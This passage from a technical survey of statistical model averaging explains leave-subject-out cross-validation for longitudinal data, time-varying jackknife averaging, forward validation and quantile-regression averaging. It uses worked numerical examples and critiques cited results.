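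The results also depend on the period, because after 1985 the US economy became less volatile and a simple autoregression became harder to beat. In cross-validated results for 1960 to 2008, the five-factor regression beat the autoregression for more than three quarters of the series at h = 1, compared with about half for 1985 to 2008. Averaging probably gained so little partly because the factors themselves added little in those years. Stock and Watson expected further improvements to come from nonlinear models or from coefficients that change over time. Other work forecasts quantiles rather than only the mean. For example, *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (Phella, 2020) averages factor-based quantile forecasts of UK growth and inflation.

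## Longitudinal data: leaving out one subject at a time

Longitudinal data contain several observations of each of many subjects, such as patients, firms or countries. For example, a clinic might measure 50 patients once a month for five months. The factor models used many series to forecast a single outcome, whereas here each subject has its own outcome and one regression with common coefficients applies to all subjects. From here on, n is the number of subjects and N is the total number of observations.

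Different subjects are usually independent, but repeated observations of the same subject are not. For example, some patients remain sicker than their age and treatment would predict, so a model's errors for them have the same sign month after month.

### How a subject's other observations leak

Leave-one-out cross-validation drops one monthly reading but keeps the same patient's other four. If that patient's errors tend to be positive, the four remaining readings pull the regression upwards for people with similar predictors. The prediction is then closer to the dropped reading than it would be for a new patient. The products of two errors from one subject no longer average to zero in the cross term of the JMA criterion.

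The size of the mistake depends on the predictor. Suppose each subject has J observations, and any two errors of the same subject have correlation ρ. If a predictor never changes within a subject, as with sex or treatment group, estimating its coefficient makes the in-sample fit too optimistic by

2σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/N

With J = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this is three times the usual 2σ²/N, but leave-one-out corrects for only 2σ²/N. For such a coefficient, 250 readings from 50 patients carry about as much information as 83 independent readings.

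For predictors that vary only over time and have the same average for every subject, the factor is 1 − ρ, or 0.5 here, because the persistent part of the error cancels out. Leave-one-out then penalises the coefficient twice as much as it should. Leave-one-out error therefore favours candidates that explain differences between subjects, but it isn't too optimistic for every candidate.

### The leave-subject-out criterion

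The remedy is to omit all of a subject's observations at once. Let f̃ₘᵢⱼ be candidate m's prediction of yᵢⱼ, the j-th outcome of subject i, from a regression estimated without subject i. Leave-subject-out averaging takes the weights in the unit simplex that minimise

LSO(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − Σₘ wₘf̃ₘᵢⱼ)²

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this way of choosing weights in *Model averaging based on leave-subject-out cross-validation*. Liu (2010) had earlier combined linear models for longitudinal data using adaptive regression by mixing, which estimates the candidates on part of the data and weights them by how well they predict the rest. The leave-subject-out (LSO) criterion is quadratic in the weights, like the JMA criterion. For least squares candidates, the block formula from leave-h-out averaging, with each subject as a block, gives the held-out errors without refitting.

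Suppose four people have two readings each. A and B are in the control group, and C and D are in the treatment group. Candidate 1 has only an intercept, and candidate 2 gives each group its own mean.

| Person | Outcomes | Candidate 1: leave-one-out errors | leave-subject-out errors | Candidate 2: leave-one-out errors | leave-subject-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (control) | −5, −3 | −5.71, −3.43 | −6.33, −4.33 | −4, −1.33 | −5, −3 |
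| B (control) | −1, 1 | −1.14, 1.14 | −1, 1 | 1.33, 4 | 3, 5 |
| C (treatment) | −1, 1 | −1.14, 1.14 | −1, 1 | −4, −1.33 | −5, −3 |
| D (treatment) | 3, 5 | 3.43, 5.71 | 4.33, 6.33 | 1.33, 4 | 3, 5 |

Under leave-one-out, candidate 2 predicts A's first reading by averaging A's second reading, −3, with B's two readings. The mean is −1, so the error is −4. Without any of A's readings, the prediction is B's mean of 0, and the error is −5.

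Leave-one-out gives candidate 2 the better score, 8.89 against 11.76, and a weight of 0.77. Leave-subject-out gives it the worse score, 17.00 against 15.22, and a weight of 0.40. For a new person in the treatment group, the leave-one-out average forecasts 1.53 and the leave-subject-out average forecasts 0.80. Each group has only two people, so the more cautious weight of 0.40 seems right.

The zero-diagonal argument also applies here, with a square block of zeros for each subject instead of a single zero for each observation. The remaining entries connect different subjects, whose errors are uncorrelated, so the expected value of the cross term is again zero. This holds for any pattern of correlation within subjects, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate that pattern.

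John Rice and Bernard Silverman used this reasoning in 1991 to choose how smooth a fitted curve should be. Xu and Huang (2012) supplied the missing theory in *Asymptotic optimality and efficient computation of the leave-subject-out cross-validation*, again for choosing smoothness rather than averaging. They proved that the leave-subject-out score is asymptotically equivalent to the fitted curve's squared distance from the true mean, apart from a term that does not depend on the smoothness chosen.

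The argument fails if subjects share shocks. A recession lowers the profits of most firms in the same year, so leaving out one firm still leaves that year's common error in the estimation sample. The criterion would then understate the error of candidates with predictors that vary by year, such as interest rates. Having few subjects is also a problem. With eight countries, each regression omits an eighth of the data, which shifts the weights towards small models.

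### The optimality theorem

Gao and colleagues proved that their weights are asymptotically optimal for squared error. A more general theorem comes from Yu, Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation*. It allows many loss functions besides squared error and includes the method of Gao and colleagues as a special case. For a fixed list of candidates, the main conditions are that

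- the number of subjects grows while the number of observations per subject stays fixed;
- each candidate's predictions converge to fixed limits, and omitting one subject does not change those limits;
- the loss changes smoothly with the prediction, and certain moments are bounded;
- ξ grows faster than √n, where ξ is now the total loss that the best average would have if every candidate were at its limit.

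The last condition applies to candidates with a fixed number of coefficients. Yu and colleagues also extend the theorem to candidate lists that grow with the sample.

That condition is restrictive because it requires the best average's loss per subject to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, if it shrinks at all, whereas the loss from estimating a fixed number of coefficients shrinks like 1/n. Under it, as in the leave-h-out theorem for vector autoregressions, the correction for estimated coefficients is negligible in the limit, so leave-one-out weights should be asymptotically optimal too. The reason to omit whole subjects is to avoid the bias calculated above, which matters in samples of ordinary size.

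Xu and Huang's conditions make it clearer which data sets are difficult. Xu and Huang define a subject's leverage as the sum of the leverages of its observations, and they require the largest subject leverage to go to zero and not be far above the average. They warn that very unbalanced data are likely to violate these conditions, for example if 10% of the subjects have 20 observations and the others have two or three. Even if every observation had the same leverage, the subjects with 20 observations would have nearly five times the average subject leverage.

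### Tests on simulated and clinical data

Gao and colleagues report that their method beat competing methods in simulations and in an empirical example. Yu and colleagues tested the same principle on outcomes that are either 0 or 1, such as poor or good health. They replaced squared error with a loss based on the log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident wrong forecasts. Their candidate models are logistic regressions estimated by generalized estimating equations, which assume a "working" pattern of correlation within subjects but give consistent estimates of the mean even if that pattern is wrong.

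The simulations used 100 to 200 subjects with four observations each and 32 to 128 candidate models, all of which lacked one relevant predictor. They compared leave-subject-out averaging with equal weights and with three ways of selecting a single candidate: leave-subject-out cross-validation and two versions of QIC, an adaptation of AIC to these models. With 200 subjects and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring observations, the average loss was 0.088 for leave-subject-out averaging, 0.093 and 0.094 for the two QICs, and 0.260 for equal weights. When the correlation was zero, the losses were 0.081 for averaging, about 0.091 for the QICs, and 0.252 for equal weights.

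Averaging lowered the loss by roughly 6% and 11% compared with QIC selection. None of the competing methods used leave-one-observation-out cross-validation, so the experiment measures the benefit of averaging but not of leaving out whole subjects. Equal weights did badly because many of the candidate models were very poor.

Yu and colleagues then used a clinical trial of a treatment for respiratory illness, with 111 participants whose status was recorded as good or poor at four monthly visits. The optional predictors are treatment, clinic, sex, age and status before the trial. All subsets of these five, each with two working correlations, give 64 candidates. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Yu and colleagues randomly split the participants into a training set and a test set, keeping each participant's visits together.

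The table shows the loss per test participant, minus the loss of the best single candidate on the same test set. For scale, a forecast of 50% at every visit would have a loss of about 5.5 before the subtraction.

| Method | 30% of participants for training: mean | median | 70% for training: mean | median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-subject-out averaging | 0.238 | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.164 |
| Equal weights | 0.249 | 0.259 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
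| Leave-subject-out selection | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.168 |
| QIC selection (Pan's version) | 0.511 | 0.268 | 0.239 | 0.173 |

With the small training sets, the mean loss of averaging was half that of leave-subject-out selection, but its median loss was only 17% lower. Most of the gain seems to come from the splits in which selection picked a very bad candidate. With the larger training sets, averaging and selection have almost the same median loss, and the other version of QIC did better than averaging in its best quarter of splits. This fits the usual pattern that averaging helps most when there are too few data to identify a good candidate.

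### Time series and vector autoregressions

Gao and colleagues also apply their method to time series whose error variances may change, as when financial markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. If the errors in a single series are uncorrelated over time, each period can be treated as a subject, and the criterion is then the same as JMA's. If they are correlated, the forecaster needs to leave out a wider window, as in leave-h-out averaging.

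Liao, Zong and colleagues (2019), in *Model averaging based on leave-subject-out cross-validation for vector autoregressions*, extended the method to VARs. The natural subject is again a period, now with several outcomes. Unexpected changes in inflation, unemployment and interest rates in one quarter are correlated with each other, but in a well-specified VAR they are not correlated with those in other quarters. Cross-validation therefore leaves out all of a quarter's outcomes together.

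This grouping doesn't change the held-out errors for the standard VAR. Every equation contains the same lags, and least squares estimates each equation separately, so one equation's outcomes never affect another's coefficients. The grouping matters for estimators that pool information across equations, as generalized least squares does when the equations have different predictors.

Liao, Zong and colleagues prove that their criterion is approximately unbiased and that its weights are asymptotically optimal. They also derive the rate at which the weights converge to those that minimise the expected squared error. This is a stronger result than optimality, which doesn't guarantee that the weights are close to the best ones, because quite different weights can have nearly the same loss if the criterion is flat. The rate for the weights also implies a rate for the loss, since near the minimum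 the excess loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best weights. In their simulations the method was generally more accurate than the usual ways of selecting and averaging models, and they add two empirical applications. Sun, Chen and Gao (2025) later derived a convergence rate for VAR weights that change over time.

### Many predictors and outliers

Leave-subject-out averaging does not model the correlation within subjects. Jiang, Lv and colleagues (2025) model it in *Robust model averaging prediction of longitudinal response with ultrahigh-dimensional covariates*, because estimates that use the correlation can be more precise. Their procedure, designed for data with far more predictors than subjects, first screens out predictors that seem irrelevant and then averages models built from the rest.

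Both steps use ranks to limit the influence of extreme observations. With squared error, a residual of 30 counts a hundred times as much as a residual of 3. A rank-based method scores each residual by its position in the ordered list, so the largest of 100 residuals has rank 100 whether its value is 3 or 30. This helps when errors are heavy-tailed but loses some precision when they are normal.

They model the correlation with a modified Cholesky decomposition, which amounts to regressing each of a subject's errors on that subject's earlier errors. The regression coefficients and residual variances determine the whole covariance matrix. Any coefficients and any positive variances give a valid matrix, so the estimation needs no further constraints.

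Jiang, Lv and colleagues prove that the screening keeps the relevant predictors with probability approaching one and that the averaged prediction converges. Their proof accounts for the uncertainty in the screening step rather than treating the list of candidates as given. In simulations, their method screened and predicted better than existing methods. They also applied it to human microbiome data with a very large number of metabolites as predictors.

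### New subjects and known subjects

A doctor may want to predict the health of a new patient or the next reading of a patient already in the data. Leave-subject-out error measures how well a model predicts for new patients. *Cross-validating mixed-effects models* likewise describes leaving out whole clusters as analogous to predicting for a newly observed cluster.

A forecast for a known patient can use that patient's earlier readings. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, half from lasting differences between patients and half from independent monthly noise, and each of many patients has five readings. The overall mean predicts a known patient's sixth reading with an expected squared error of 1, and the patient's own mean predicts it with an error of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. The best weighted average of the two puts a weight of 0.83 on the patient's own mean and has an error of 0.583.

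Leave-one-out averaging gives that candidate a weight of 0.80, slightly less because each held-out mean uses only four readings. Its error is 0.584, so the leak is useful here. Leave-subject-out cannot score the patient's own mean, because none of that patient's readings remain to compute it, and the matrix to invert in the block formula becomes singular.

Leave-one-out is less suitable for a known subject if the monthly noise is correlated over time, because it predicts March from February and April, and a forecaster predicting March doesn't yet have April. Predicting each subject's last observation from the earlier ones would match forecasting more closely. Another approach is to average mixed-effects models, which treat each subject's deviation as a random draw and shrink its estimate towards zero. Zhang, Zou and Liang (2014), in *Model averaging and weight choice in linear mixed-effects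 models*, choose the weights for such models by minimising an unbiased estimate of the squared risk, without omitting any data.

The two problems overlap if a subject's earlier outcomes are used as predictors, as health status before treatment is in the respiratory trial. Leave-subject-out can score such a candidate because it estimates the coefficients without the subject but still uses the subject's earlier outcome to make the prediction. In the example with monthly readings, a regression on the previous reading has a slope of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.75. The patient's own mean has a smaller error, 0.6, but the regression can be used for any new patient after a single visit.

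## Relationships that change over time

The methods so far give each candidate model one weight for the whole sample, which assumes that the candidates' relative merits stay the same, but economic relationships often shift. *Time-varying model averaging* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that most models for forecasting output growth lost their predictive ability in the mid-1970s. It also cites estimates in which the effect of dividend yields on stock returns has opposite signs before and after 1991.

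Suppose a predictor x, with mean 0 and variance 1, has an effect on the outcome that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the sample to 0 at the end. The two candidates are a forecast of zero and a regression on x. In a long sample, the regression's coefficient is about 0.5, the average effect. Its squared bias averages 1/12 over the sample, compared with 1/3 for the zero forecast, and JMA gives it a weight of 1. Because JMA chooses the weights that do best over the whole sample, it forecasts 0.5x for the next period, when x no longer has any effect and the zero forecast would be better.

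### Separate weights for each date

Sun, Hong and colleagues let both the coefficients and the weights change smoothly over time. Their method, time-varying jackknife model averaging (TVJMA), works as follows:

1. Choose a kernel, a function that gives distant dates less weight. Theirs is k(u) = 0.75(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. In the regression for period t, the observation from period s gets the weight k((s − t)/(Tb)). The bandwidth b is the reach of the window on each side, as a share of the T periods.
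2. Estimate every candidate at every date by weighted least squares with these weights.
3. Compute each candidate's jackknife residual ẽₘₜ from the same regression without observation t. The leverage shortcut still works, with the leverage from the weighted regression.
4. For period t, find the weights in the unit simplex that minimise CVₜ(w) = Σₛ k((s − t)/(Tb)) (Σₘ wₘẽₘₛ)².
5. To forecast period T + 1, use the coefficients and weights for period T.

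The local criterion is quadratic in the weights, so each date needs one standard quadratic program. A forecaster needs to solve only the program for the last date. With a flat kernel and b ≥ 1, every observation counts equally at every date and the method reduces to JMA.

The theory treats each coefficient as a function of t/T, the position in the sample. A longer sample then gives more observations around each position, as if one recorded the same history more often. Without this assumption, a longer sample would not make the estimate for a given date more precise.

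### The end of the sample

A forecaster needs estimates for period T, when there are no later observations to put in the window. With this kernel, the variance of the estimated coefficient on a predictor with variance 1 is about 0.6σ²/(Tb) in mid-sample, if the window fits within the sample, and 1.2σ²/(Tb) at the last date. The bias is also larger at the last date. In mid-sample, earlier and later observations bias the estimate in opposite directions under a steady drift, so these biases cancel out and the remaining bias is of order b². At the last date, all the observations bias the estimate in the same direction, and the bias is of order b. In the example, the estimated effect for period T is 0.375b instead of 0.

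The forecast depends heavily on the bandwidth. Sun and colleagues use b = 2.34T^(−1/5), which is 0.93 for 100 periods, so the window for the last date reaches back 93 periods and the estimated effect is 0.35. The local criterion gives the regression a weight of about 0.8 because its held-out predictions near the end are too large. The resulting forecast is about 0.28x, which is better than JMA's 0.5x but still far from zero.

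Sun, Hong and Cai (2025), in *State-Varying Model Averaging Prediction*, multiply the same bandwidth rule by the standard deviation of the smoothing variable. If that variable is time as a share of the sample, its standard deviation is 0.29 and the bandwidth would be 0.27. The estimated effect would fall to 0.10, but the coefficient's variance would be about 4.4 times that of an ordinary regression on the full sample.

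The TVJMA paper acknowledges that the method's performance is sometimes a bit sensitive to the bandwidth b, and it leaves the best choice to later work. Its theorem on the coefficients is another reason to prefer a narrower window. In mid-sample, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(Tb) if the bandwidth falls at least as fast as T^(−1/5). Near the ends of the sample, the bandwidth must fall at least as fast as T^(−1/3), but the paper's bandwidth falls more slowly than that.

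Chen and Maung (2020), in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, address estimation at the end of the sample. They take the individual forecasts as given and regress the outcome on them, with combination weights that vary over time and need not lie in the simplex. Their local linear method fits a level and a slope around each date, which would remove the lag but raises the variance at the last date to about 4.5σ²/(Tb). They cut this variance by more than 70% by adding a mirror image of the past observations, as if these came after the last date.

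However, mirroring the data seems to undo the benefit of fitting a slope. Mirrored data are symmetric around the forecast date, so the fitted slope is always zero, and the estimate is the same as a one-sided weighted average, with the same variance of 1.2σ²/(Tb). The estimate should therefore again have a lag of order b. Chen and Maung's formula for the bias contains only a term of order b², which appears to be right only if the weights are flat at the forecast date.

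Their bandwidth choice is more convincing. They pick the b that minimizes average squared error when each date's estimate omits that date's outcome, and prove that the ratio of this b to the best bandwidth converges to one. The mirrored observations all come from the past, so each of these errors is a forecast error.

### What the optimality theorem covers

The TVJMA theorem concerns one date t at a time. The loss is the usual one, but with kernel weights around that date:

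Lₜ(w) = Σₛ k((s − t)/(Tb)) (μ̂ₛ(w) − μₛ)²

Sun and colleagues prove that the TVJMA weights are asymptotically optimal for this loss among all weights in the simplex. Their results cover normal errors with quite general correlation, independent errors from any distribution with finite moments, and regressions on past outcomes with independent shocks. The series need only be locally stationary, meaning they behave like stationary series over short stretches. As in the theorems for constant weights, the smallest expected loss must grow without limit, which rules out a correct candidate model.

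Sun, Hong and Cai object that this result, like those for the later versions, is about fit within the sample and not about forecasts. The objection is especially strong for the last date, where the loss depends on fitted values for the preceding periods. Most of those values use observations from after their own date, which the forecast for T + 1 cannot do. The forecast's coefficients have up to twice the variance of those behind the fitted values, so the criterion probably gives large candidates too much weight.

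### Simulations and stock returns

The simulations use 50 to 200 periods, 11 to 18 nested candidates and 1,000 samples per setting. The coefficients follow one of five patterns, such as growth with the cube of time, a single jump that doubles them after 30% of the sample, or a rise and fall. The competing methods with constant coefficients are JMA, MMA and averaging with weights based on AIC or BIC. Those with time-varying coefficients are selection and averaging by a small-sample AIC.

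TVJMA had the lowest error in most settings, and in two of the five patterns it always beat the other methods. With the single jump, it was best when the sample exceeded 50 periods. A time-varying version that leaves out several observations did slightly better than TVJMA when the predictors explained much of the variation in the outcome, except in the design with lagged outcomes.

Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude. All the coefficients rise and fall together, so the predictors' order of importance never changes. The error is averaged over all dates in the sample, so the difficult last date has little effect on it. No competing method combines time-varying coefficients with constant jackknife weights, so the gain could come mostly from letting the coefficients vary.

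There is also no design with constant coefficients, where the flexibility would only reduce accuracy. The closest is a sample of 50 periods with a weak signal, where JMA and MMA sometimes had slightly to moderately lower errors. If nothing changes over 100 periods, the bandwidth of 0.93 raises the variance of each estimated coefficient at the last date by 29%. The weights are also noisier, because distant errors count for less in the criterion.

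Sun and colleagues test the methods on real data by forecasting the quarterly return on the S&P 500 in excess of the Treasury bill rate. The 14 nested candidate models use up to 14 predictors, such as the default spread and the dividend yield, and the estimation data begin in 1947. They report thirteen forecast periods, which start between 1967 and 2003 and all end in 2005, and the table shows eight. Each entry is one minus the ratio of the method's squared error to that of the historical average return, so a negative number means the historical average was more accurate.

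| Forecasts start | TVJMA | JMA | MMA | Small-sample AIC averaging, changing coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| 1976 | 0.037 | 0.003 | −0.017 | −0.040 |
| 1982 | −0.106 | −0.183 | −0.206 | −0.138 |
| 1988 | −0.263 | −0.377 | −0.409 | −0.252 |
| 1991 | −0.224 | −0.219 | −0.235 | −0.224 |
| 1997 | −0.042 | −0.037 | −0.054 | −0.101 |
| 2000 | 0.013 | 0.069 | −0.021 | −0.132 |
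| 2003 | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.291 | −0.056 |

TVJMA beat JMA in ten of the thirteen periods and was the best of seven methods in seven periods. But the periods overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than thirteen separate tests would be. TVJMA's squared error was 8% lower than JMA's in the period starting in 1988 but slightly higher in the one starting in 1991, so almost all of the 8% advantage seems to come from 1988 to 1990. JMA also beat TVJMA in the periods starting in 1997 and 2000, by about 6% in the second. The historical average beat all seven methods in six of the thirteen periods.

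### Penalties, factors and vector autoregressions

Local estimates are especially imprecise for large candidate models, so Sun, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Penalized time-varying model averaging*, add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They derive the rate at which the weights converge when every candidate is misspecified, and apply the method to inflation.

Chen, Hong and Li (2024), in *Time-varying forecast combination for factor-augmented regressions with smooth structural changes*, let the weights on factor models change over time, whereas Cheng and Hansen keep them constant. They also choose the weights by cross-validation.

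In *Model Averaging for Time–Varying Vector Autoregressions*, Sun, Chen and Gao average VARs with different numbers of lags, each estimated by the local linear method. They choose the weights without held-out regressions, so the method takes little compute. Their criterion is the kernel-weighted squared error, scaled by the inverse of a local error covariance matrix, plus λ times the weighted average number of coefficients in the candidates. The Mallows penalty corresponds to λ = 2, but they use λ = 2 ln(Tb), where T is the number of periods and b is the bandwidth. With 100 periods and a bandwidth of T^(−1/5), λ is 7.4, almost four times the Mallows value. Their optimality theorem allows a finite number of sudden breaks, but in the case they work out, the number of candidates can grow no faster than T^(1/20), which is 1.4 for 1,000 periods.

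Sun, Chen and Gao tested the method on US output, the output price deflator and the federal funds rate, with 100 quarters of data for each estimate and up to five lags. For one-quarter forecasts of output from 1984 to 2008, the root mean squared error was 0.0068, against 0.0084 for equal weights and 0.0141 for selection by AIC. With forecasts up to 2015, it was 0.0067, against 0.0103 for equal weights. They describe the gains over equal weights as 19% and 54%, but the first is relative to the error of equal weights and the second to the error of their own method. Measured the same way as the first, the second gain is 35%.

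The comparison gives less support for modelling changing relationships than it appears to, because every competitor averages or selects among the same time-varying VARs. It omits a VAR with constant coefficients, which would have shown whether the time variation itself helps. With three variables and five lags, the local linear method estimates 32 coefficients per equation, and with a bandwidth of T^(−1/5) the window at the last date contains only about 40 quarters. Any method that avoids the largest models will therefore do well against competitors that don't.

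### Validating only on later data

Leave-out criteria predict each observation partly from later data, so a prediction for 1990 may use data for 1995. For a stationary series this is harmless if the omitted window is wide enough. If the relationship is drifting, however, the criterion overstates how well the candidates forecast, because later data help to interpolate the relationship in 1990, while a forecaster has to extrapolate from earlier data.

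Forward validation predicts each outcome using only earlier observations, as in the accumulated prediction errors for trending series. *Optimal model averaging based on forward-validation* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) uses it to choose constant weights for candidates that may differ in estimation window as well as predictors. A forecaster can therefore average a regression on the latest 40 quarters, which adapts quickly, with one on all 160, which is more precise. In the example with the vanishing effect, a regression on the last 25% of the sample would estimate an effect of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Zhang and Zhang prove that the weights achieve the lowest possible squared prediction risk, and they illustrate the method by forecasting the equity premium.

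Lv and Li (2026), in *Rank-based Model Average Estimator for Average Treatment Effects*, use a growing window. For each period t in the second half of the sample, they estimate every candidate on periods 1 to t − 1 and predict period t. Their purpose is to measure the effect of a policy, by forecasting what would have happened without it, and they use a rank-based loss. With squared error instead, the criterion would be

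GW(w) = Σₜ (yₜ − Σₘ wₘf̂ₘₜ)², for t = T/2 + 1, …, T

where f̂ₘₜ is candidate m's forecast from the data before t. They object that ordinary K-fold cross-validation shuffles the observations at random and so breaks up the dependence between neighbouring periods.

In the example, the growing-window criterion gives the regression a weight of 0.42, compared with 1 under JMA, because the regression's forecasts were consistently too large in the second half. The combined forecast is 0.21x, which is closer to the truth than the 0.28x from TVJMA with its wide bandwidth, even though the growing-window criterion uses no kernel.

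A drawback of forward validation is its smaller number of predictions. With 100 periods, a growing window that starts forecasting halfway through yields 50 held-out errors instead of 100, so the averages that determine the weights have standard errors about 1.4 times as large. The training samples are also shorter than the one used for the final forecast. Averaged over the second half, the estimation variance is 1.39 times that of the full sample, which shifts the weights towards smaller models.

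This tilt adds little error. In the earlier example of two candidates for which equal weights were best, inflating the variance by 39% raises the small candidate's weight to 0.58 and the error by only 3%. The main drawback of forward validation is therefore the noise in the weights, which matters most when the sample is short and the list of candidates is long. If the relationship has not changed, forward validation leaves the coefficients as precise as before, whereas a kernel makes them less precise.

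Some criteria with "forward validation" in their name keep data from after the observation being predicted. Sun, Hong and Cai let the weights depend on an economic state variable instead of the date, so that a forecast made in a recession can draw on earlier recessions. For h-step forecasts, their criterion omits only the h observations ending with the one to predict and keeps all later ones. For one-step forecasts, this is a local version of leave-one-out. For longer horizons, it keeps h − 1 later observations whose errors share shocks with the error of the predicted observation. Hansen's wider window would remove them.

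They prove optimality for the forecast itself, but only for stationary series. In all 24 of their simulation settings, the method had a lower MSFE than equal weights and the other competitors. In *Optimal model averaging based on leave-h-out forward-validation for threshold autoregressive models*, Xi, Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for models that switch between regimes.

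## Quantile forecasts and other loss functions

Most of the methods so far forecast the mean of the outcome and score the forecast by squared error, but some users need a quantile forecast. A finance ministry may want to know how bad next year's growth could plausibly be, and a bank needs enough capital to cover all but its worst losses. The τ quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. If the 10% quantile of growth is −1%, there is a 10% chance that growth will be below −1%.

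### The check loss

Nobody observes a quantile, even afterwards, so the forecaster has to score the forecast against the outcome. For a forecast q and an outcome y, let e = y − q. The check loss is

ρ(e) = τe if e ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|e| if e < 0

If the forecast of the 10% quantile of growth is −1% and growth turns out to be 2%, the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If growth is −4%, the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is nine times as large even though both outcomes are equally far from the forecast.

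This asymmetry makes the τ-quantile the best forecast. Raising q slightly by δ lowers the loss by τδ when the outcome is above q and raises it by (1 − τ)δ when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome is below q with probability τ. In quantile regression, the coefficients are likewise estimated by minimising the total check loss.

*Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) includes this loss in a wider family, |τ − 1{e ≤ 0}| · |e|ᵖ, where 1{e ≤ 0} is 1 if e ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Setting p = 1 gives the check loss. Setting p = 2 and τ = 0.5 gives half the squared error, and therefore the JMA weights. Other values of τ with p = 2 give an asymmetric squared error.

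A predictor that doesn't help forecast the mean can still help forecast a quantile. Suppose growth is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 in calm years and 3 in turbulent ones, which are equally common. An indicator of turbulence doesn't help forecast the mean or the median, but the 10% quantile is −1.28 in calm years and −3.84 in turbulent ones. The best constant forecast of that quantile is about −2.58, and growth falls below it in 0.5% of calm years and 19.5% of turbulent years. Using the indicator lowers the expected check loss by about 17%. The weights should therefore be able to differ between quantiles.

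### Jackknife weights for quantile regressions

Lu and Su (2015), in *Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions*, extended JMA to this problem. Let q̃ₘᵢ be candidate m's forecast of the τ quantile for observation i, from a quantile regression on the other n − 1 observations. The weights minimise

CV(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − Σₘ wₘq̃ₘᵢ)

over the unit simplex, separately for each τ. The criterion is no longer quadratic, but the forecaster can turn it into a linear programme, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. To do this, split each held-out error into a positive part uᵢ and a negative part vᵢ. Then minimise

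Σᵢ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ], subject to yᵢ = Σₘ wₘq̃ₘᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ

with all the u, v and w non-negative and the weights summing to one. A linear programme always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region. With two candidates, this means that either one of them gets all the weight or the combined forecast equals one of the outcomes exactly. A small change in the data can therefore make the weights jump, especially in a small sample.

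The leverage shortcut does not work for quantile regression. A quantile regression with k coefficients normally passes exactly through k of the observations. Their ordinary residuals are zero, and rescaling a zero cannot give the error the regression would make if it were estimated without that observation. The forecaster therefore has to re-estimate every candidate model n times, leaving out one observation each time. With 150 observations and 15 candidates, that is 2,250 regressions for each quantile.

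Lu and Su also proposed a cheaper, Mallows-type criterion, which Phella calls the quantile regression information criterion (QRIC). It adds a penalty to the total in-sample check loss:

Σᵢ ρ(êᵢ(w)) + [τ(1 − τ)/f] Σₘ wₘkₘ

Here êᵢ(w) is the combined forecast's ordinary residual, kₘ is the number of coefficients, and f is the density of the errors at the τ quantile. QRIC needs only one regression per candidate, but f is hard to estimate in the tails, where there are few observations. Using a single f also requires the error distribution to be the same for all values of the predictors, which is false in the example with turbulent years. Lu and Su chose the jackknife because it allows that distribution to depend on the predictors.

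The penalty also shows why estimation error matters more in the tails. Half of the penalty corresponds to the loss that each estimated coefficient adds to new forecasts. With normal errors and 100 observations, a coefficient adds about 0.8% to the unavoidable loss at the median and about 2.2% at the 5% quantile. Averaging reduces this kind of error, so it should help most at extreme quantiles. In the working paper version, Lu and Su report significant gains in simulations over other selection and averaging methods, "especially for extreme quantiles".

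The main design, which later papers reuse, has 1,000 standard normal predictors, and the coefficient on the j-th is proportional to 1/j. The samples have 50, 100 or 150 observations. There are 11, 13 or 15 nested candidate models, and the largest has as many predictors as there are candidates. In one version, the error is a normal variable multiplied by the sum of the squares of the first six predictors. The candidates contain no squares, so none of the methods compared can follow the resulting movement in the tails. Lu and Su also applied the method to quantiles of excess stock returns and of wages.

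### What the optimality result means

Lu and Su proved that their weights are asymptotically optimal for the final prediction error, the expected check loss on a new observation. The result holds even if all the candidate models are wrong and the number of coefficients in them grows with the sample size.

This property is weaker than the optimality of JMA, because the final prediction error includes the loss that remains even when the true quantile is known. For example, if that unavoidable loss is 0.100, the best average adds 0.004 and the chosen weights add 0.008, the ratio of the two prediction errors is 0.108/0.104, or about 1.04, even though the chosen weights add twice as much loss as the best average. If the best average approaches the true quantile as the sample grows, the ratio also goes to one for any other method that approaches the true quantile, however slowly.

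The theorem in Yu and colleagues' general framework subtracts the unavoidable loss, so it is more informative where it applies. But its √n condition, described in the section on longitudinal data, rules out candidate models that approach the truth quickly.

### One set of weights for several quantiles

Separate weights for each quantile can produce contradictory forecasts, such as a 10% quantile above the 20% quantile. Wang and Zou (2019), in *Jackknife Model Averaging for Composite Quantile Regression*, avoid this by estimating several quantiles together. Each candidate model has one set of slopes and a separate intercept for each quantile, and they choose a single weight vector to minimise the held-out check loss averaged over observations and quantiles. The slopes are more precise because all the quantiles contribute to them.

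However, composite regression assumes that predictors shift the whole distribution without changing its shape. In the example with turbulent years, the 5% and 95% quantiles move in opposite directions, so the best common slope is zero and the composite forecast gives the same range in calm and turbulent years. Lu and Su's separate regressions would capture the difference. Composite regression therefore suits a distribution with a stable shape better than it suits measuring changes in risk.

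Wang and Zou prove optimality if MK²k̄² ln(n)/n goes to zero, where k̄ is the number of predictors in the largest candidate. In their simulations, which follow Lu and Su's design with the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, both M and k̄ are about 3n^(1/3). Mk̄² is then about 27n and the quantity grows without limit, so the theorem does not cover a list of candidates that grows by this rule. Wang and Zou report that the method performed well in the simulations and on stock returns and wages. You, Wang and Zou (2024) published the journal version under the same title.

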